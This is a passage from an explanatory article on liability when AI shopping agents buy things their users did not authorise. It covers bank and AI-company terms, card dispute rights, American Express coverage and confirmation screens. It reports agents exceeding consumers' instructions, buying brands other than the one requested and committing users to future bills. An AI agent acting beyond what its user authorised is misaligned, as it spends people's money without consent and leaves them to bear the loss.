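Some banks have written this into their terms. Under a change that took effect on November 24, Wells Fargo may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer (*We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, 2026). Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that customers are responsible even when the agent makes a mistake, and that several of the largest US banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. JPMorgan Chase goes further and blocks agents from shopping with a credit card the customer has given them, according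 to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

AI companies generally don't accept the loss either. Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that under all four, the user bears most of the risk of relying on the output. None of the companies expressly accepted a duty of loyalty or care. Greenwood recommends that companies building shopping agents on these models promise more in their own terms.

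Greenwood explains that section 10(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act can let a customer cancel an electronic transaction made in error if the system gave them no chance to confirm or correct it. The Act is a model law that US states have enacted with variations, so whether section 10(b) covers a particular agent's purchase depends on the state and the facts.

The customer's chances also depend on how they paid. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, and that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. At the same event, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give the companies best able to improve the agents a strong reason to do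 so. Financial services lawyers expect these questions to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that a group of six banks also wants better evidence and has called for an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

American Express plans to cover some of these losses. In a Digital Commerce 360 article (2026), an Amex executive called an error that is the agent's alone a new situation "that has not been figured out", but said the company would back both the customer and the merchant. The terms published in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* would cover purchases that deviate from an intent the cardholder has authenticated, but only for certain US credit cards and agents registered with the company.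 Kiplinger describes Amex as the only card provider currently offering such protection, while Amex's own page presents it as a future benefit.

The terms resemble the legal tests in two ways. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible, so the merchant gets a chance to put things right before Amex pays. Amex may also refuse claims based on a subjective request, such as "best" or "really nice". A claim based on a request for brand A paper would be much easier to prove than one based on a request for an elegant cover.

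Confirmation screens may make claims harder to win. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI and American Express extended to more cardholders in December 2026, the user checks the final cart and confirms each purchase (Apetrei, 2026, *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*). This step would have stopped the Davos sponsorship if the user had read the screen. But a user who confirms a cart containing brand B will find it hard to argue later that they authorised only brand A.

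Kiplinger also recommends giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. The balance caps what the agent can spend from the account even if the check, the bank and the merchant all miss a mistake, but it can't stop the agent from agreeing to a bill that arrives next year.
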